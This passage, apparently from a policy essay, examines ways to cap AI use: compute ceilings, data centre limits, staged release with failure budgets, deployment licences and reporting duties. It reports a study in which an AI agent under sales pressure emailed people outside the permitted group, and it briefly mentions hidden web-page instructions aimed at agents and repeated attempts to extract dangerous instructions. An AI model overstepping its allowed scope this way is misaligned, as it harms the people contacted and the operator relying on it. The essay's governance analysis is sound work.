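where N is the number of parameters (the weights), D the number of tokens in the training data, d the number of answers and I the number of tokens per answer. Ord's typical values for a model like GPT-4 are 10^12 parameters, 10^13 training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. Training then takes 10^25 operations and each answer 10^15, so answers overtake training after 10 billion of them. At 100 million requests a day, that takes 100 days. If the model reasons at ten times the length, it takes ten days. A regulator that set the lifetime ceiling at ten times the training compute would allow almost three years of use in the first case and about 100 days in the second.

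The count would restart with each new model unless the cap covered all of a developer's models. Efficiency gains would also allow more use under the same cap.

### Limits on data centres

Voters and state governments in the United States have limited the supply of computing power without reviewing any AI model. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that people in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres on November 3, 2026, and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counted 45 measures, because trackers differ on what to include. The most common type caps a site's electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Others require public consent for large projects or pause approvals for a set period, such as 180 days. One in Kansas places a ten-year ban on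 data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters rejected data centre development. Their reasons had little to do with how AI models behave. An organiser in northern Florida quoted in the article heard about utility bills and data centres at almost every door.

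New York acted earlier and over a wider area. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul paused discretionary state environmental permits for any new data centre that can use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until the state finishes a study of the industry's effects, which Hochul expects to take about a year. The order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The order exempts data centres that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care or education. In May, very large electricity users, including data centres, with a combined demand of more than 12 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the state's grid, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026).

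A utility can measure electricity use without relying on an AI company's records, although critics of the local thresholds say they are hard to measure. A 25-megawatt limit still allows a great deal of use. If computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip takes 1 kilowatt, including cooling, a site at the limit could hold the equivalent of 25,000 H100s. The earlier estimate for OpenAI's computers implies at most about 20 typical coding agents per H100, so this site could run up to 500,000 agents at once.

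Companies can also build several smaller sites or move to another state. Digital Realty, which operates data centres, told Reuters that New York's pause would probably push investment elsewhere. Ord's analysis suggests that limiting the size of each site restricts training more than use, because developers can spread the work of answering requests over many locations much more easily. Local limits will therefore slow the growth of total use only if enough places adopt them. They also slow the growth of streaming and online banking.

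### Staged release with a failure budget

In a staged release, the developer allows a limited amount of use, and a reviewer examines the results before the next stage begins. The clearest recent example was OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6, though it limited the number of organisations rather than the amount of use. A reviewer could set the size of each stage with the rule of three.

Suppose a developer tests a model on one million requests that resemble expected use and finds no failures of a specified kind. The failure rate is then at most about 3 per million, with 95% confidence. If the reviewer will tolerate 30 failures before reviewing the model again, the reviewer can cap use at 30 ÷ 0.000003 = 10 million further requests. If these also produce no failures, the evidence now covers 11 million requests, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to 0.27 per million, and the same limit of 30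 failures allows 110 million more requests.

| Requests so far without a failure | Highest plausible rate, per million | Further requests allowed | Time at 100 million requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 | 10 million | 2.4 hours |
| 11 million | 0.27 | 110 million | 26 hours |
| 121 million | 0.025 | 1.2 billion | 12 days |

A large service would use up the requests allowed in the first stage in an afternoon, before a reviewer could read anything. To get a week for the first check, the reviewer would have to limit the service to about 1.4 million requests a day, or 1.4% of its normal traffic.

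Most models will produce some failures. If the developer finds ten during the first stage, the highest plausible rate is about 1.5 per million, and the next stage is 19 million requests instead of 110 million. If it finds all 30, the next stage is only 8 million, which is smaller than the first. A reviewer might reasonably ask for a repair at that point.

The budget of 30 failures is an average at the worst plausible rate, so at that rate the count would exceed 30 nearly half the time. To reduce this risk to 5%, the first stage would have to be limited to about 7.5 million requests. The calculation also assumes that the developer notices every failure. If its monitoring finds only half of them, the worst plausible rate doubles and each stage should be half as long.

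The cap must count requests across every company that sells the model. If three cloud companies each had an allowance of 10 million requests, the worst case would triple to 90 failures. Deciding where a successor model should start is harder. If it starts again from one million requests, a developer that releases new models every few months will spend much of its time in early stages. But if it inherits the old model's record, the reviewer is relying on evidence about a different model. Replaying old conversations with the successor could justify a larger first stage, but not a full transfer of the old model's record. A model with open weights can have only one stage, because the developer can't return to a smaller one after publishing the files.

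### When the traffic changes

The limit of 3 failures per million requests holds only while real requests resemble the test requests. Suppose the failure occurs only in long agent jobs, and those jobs produced only 1,000 of the million test requests, or 0.1%. A test with no failures then rules out only failure rates above 0.3% per agent request. As customers use agents for a larger share of their requests, the upper limit on the overall failure rate rises.

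| Share of agent requests | Highest plausible overall rate, per million | Worst plausible case in 10 million requests | Requests allowed by a budget of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (as in the test) | 3 | 30 failures | 10 million |
| 1% | 30 | 300 failures | 1 million |
| 10% | 300 | 3,000 failures | 100,000 |

The model is the same in every row. A developer that expects agents to reach 10% of requests can restore the original stage if it tests 100,000 agent requests without a failure. It would be better to count failures separately for each kind of use. The approval could also require a new check when the mix of uses shifts, even if the total has not reached 10 million.

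New customers may also set a model up differently. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) told an agent at a simulated asset manager in Hong Kong to email quarterly results to existing clients who were professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. In the relevant runs, only 14 of the 415 contacts qualified. A simulated manager sent six messages complaining about the low numbers but never gave permission to break a rule.

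When the agent's instructions included the three conditions, it emailed people outside the permitted group in 4 of 15 runs. With the same model, data and pressure, but instructions that mentioned only helping with client communications and reporting, it did so in 13 of 15 runs, and in one run it reached 220 people. When four safeguards were used together (a stated purpose, a restricted contact search, a log and a check before each email), it emailed no one outside the group in 15 runs.

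The runs all involved one invented firm, and nearly all used a single model. Voroshilov also designed the safeguards and has a commercial interest in advising companies on AI governance. But the gap between 4 and 13 runs is large, and it matters for staged release. If careful companies get a model first and small firms with vague instructions get it later, the failure rate under this kind of pressure could triple between stages with no change in the model. A cap inside the deployment would also help. A limit of 20 emails per job would not have interfered with the legitimate task, and it would have stopped the worst run after 20 people had been emailed, though it would not have prevented the first wrong email.

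### Approvals tied to a failure rate or a deployment

Two proposals from 2026 would make approvals more specific. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that an authority decide in advance which probability of failure is acceptable and for which range of inputs. A statistical test then uses only the system's outputs to calculate an upper limit on its failure rate. The system passes if the limit is below the acceptable rate. The approach is based on aviation, where a flight-control function may fail at most once in a billion hours.

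The method suits narrow systems best. Levy and Perl demonstrate it on automatic braking for cars and checked it against exact calculations on networks of about 300 neurons. It assumes that certain scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a transformation. They acknowledge that this isn't always true, for example with language models and random typing errors. The certificate covers random mistakes but not deliberate attacks. It is also only as reliable as the sample of inputs, so it would fail in the agent example above.

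Limiting the failure rate per request does not limit the number of failures, which grows with use. An authority could instead decide how many failures a day it will accept and set the rate from that. If it accepts 30 failures a day and expects 100 million requests a day, the rate must be below 0.3 per million requests, which takes 10 million trials without a failure to show. The certificate would then lapse if use passed 100 million requests a day.

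*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes to license a particular use of a system, such as one clinical task in one hospital, instead of the model behind it. An engine would score the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and every score would have to reach a threshold set for that country and sector. The operator would receive a digitally signed certificate with an expiry date, which the authority could revoke after a serious incident.

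Saparning defines a deployment by its model, data, possible actions, human supervision, technical controls and intended use. The definition leaves out how much the system is used, so a triage system gets the same certificate whether it sees ten patients a day or 10,000. The authority could still impose a cap, because it can approve a deployment with conditions that software can check automatically. The proposal has not been put into practice, and its scores have not been tested. Certifying each deployment separately would also miss an error shared by thousands of hospitals.

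### A duty to report volume

Reporting requirements don't limit a model's use, but every other way to limit it depends on a reliable count of use. Providers already keep token records for billing, and Ansari concludes that a regulator could require such accounting and expect companies to comply soon. The records also separate reasoning tokens from answer tokens, so a monthly report could show the growth in compute per request that concerns Ord.

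China's rules for companion chatbots come closest to a real duty concerning use, since providers must report how many users they have and how long those users spend on the service. Ansari compares compute thresholds from the EU, a revoked American order and the emerging British code, and none of them imposes an obligation for running a model.

Inspecting individual requests raises serious privacy concerns, but reporting a monthly total for each model doesn't require anyone to read them. False reports are harder to deal with. Special hardware can certify which program ran on a computer, but Ansari found that none of the four providers offered this through its model API. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer are still far too slow for the largest models. For now, auditors would have to compare the reports with customers' bills and the providers' spending on computers.

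Resellers and companies that host open-weight models would need to report as well, as Röttger and colleagues propose for user numbers.

### Regulating the company

Any count kept for a single model can restart when the company releases a successor, but the company stays the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to large developers instead of to particular models or uses. As an example, they suggest the rules could cover developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

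Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with large financial firms, whose risks depend on what the whole firm does from day to day. Their example is an AI system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and agencies use. An attack on it, such as hidden instructions on web pages that its agents read, could disrupt a large part of the economy even if the model had no dangerous abilities of its own. They conclude that a widely used system needs continuous monitoring, because no examination of the model alone can show that the system is safe.

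This is a good argument for considering volume of use, but research spending is a poor measure of it. A company that hosts other developers' open models for millions of people may spend little on research. The proposal also leaves open what the covered companies would have to do. A volume rule would fit the proposal well. It would set one ceiling or reporting duty for all of a company's models, including those it sells through other companies' clouds.

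Supervisors would need the power to act on what they learn. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* reports a suggestion that they be able to delay, change or undo a deployment. A 2026 Lawfare article discusses a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. The US administration is considering such a body. Critics expect that the industry will capture it or that it will overregulate the industry. In response, the article recommends careful design of the body's governance and government supervision of it. An industry body would know how to count tokens, but its members would have an interest in generous limits.

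### Objections to caps

Caps block useful requests along with harmful ones. If an average request is worth ten cents to the user and the failure rate is 3 per million, refusing requests does more good than harm only if the average failure costs more than about $33,000. A deleted company database might cost that much, but a wrong recipe wouldn't. Regulators could reduce this problem by budgeting only for serious failures and by raising the limit quickly when a model does well, as in the staged example. The same dispute arises over data centres. In *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, Coen (2026) quotes a property lawyer who argues that New York needs the jobs and that states in the way of progress "will be left behind".

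Limits can also protect companies that are already large. According to the National Law Review, owners of existing data centres are likely to face less competition and may charge higher rents. A ceiling based on each developer's current traffic would similarly protect the largest developers. Giving every new model the same first-stage limit would instead favour small companies, since a start-up with 100,000 requests a day would take more than three months to reach 10 million. However, reviews cost small companies proportionately more, so Ball and Ramakrishnan want the threshold for review set high enough to exempt start-ups.

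Antitrust law is an obstacle if developers agree on caps among themselves, because American courts are generally hostile to competitors who jointly restrict output. A limit that one company sets alone or that a government imposes doesn't raise this problem. Rules from a self-regulatory organisation with legal authority and a government supervisor would probably be easier to defend than a private agreement, though the statute granting that authority would have to settle the point.

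A company that caps use can also lose users to competitors. In July 2026, Anthropic cut its regular subscription limits by a third and let subscribers on its more expensive plans use Fable 5 for only half of what remained. It had originally planned to remove the model from subscriptions. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* attributes the change of plan largely to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which offered similar performance at a third of the cost. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 access plans change from July 20* also cites pressure from new Chinese open-weight models.

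If a cap moves 10 million requests from a model that fails 3 times per million to a rival that fails 10 times per million, failures rise from 30 to 100. A cap on all developers in a country would prevent much of this shift, but users could still move to open-weight models or services abroad. This objection is weaker when the cap is meant to reduce the load that a model's use puts on people downstream. Software maintainers would benefit from a limit on automated scanning even if some customers switched to rivals, provided the limit applied to those rivals too.

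A budget of 30 failures makes no sense for a harm that must not happen even once. Limiting total use does little to prevent such a harm, but limiting retries can help. A customer with 50 requests a minute can send 72,000 a day. If one in 10,000 attempts to get dangerous instructions succeeds, a customer who uses every request to try is almost certain to succeed within a day. If the provider closes the account after 100 blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 1%. Someone who can open 100 accounts gets 10,000 attempts and a 63% chance, so the protection depends on how well the provider checks who its customers are.
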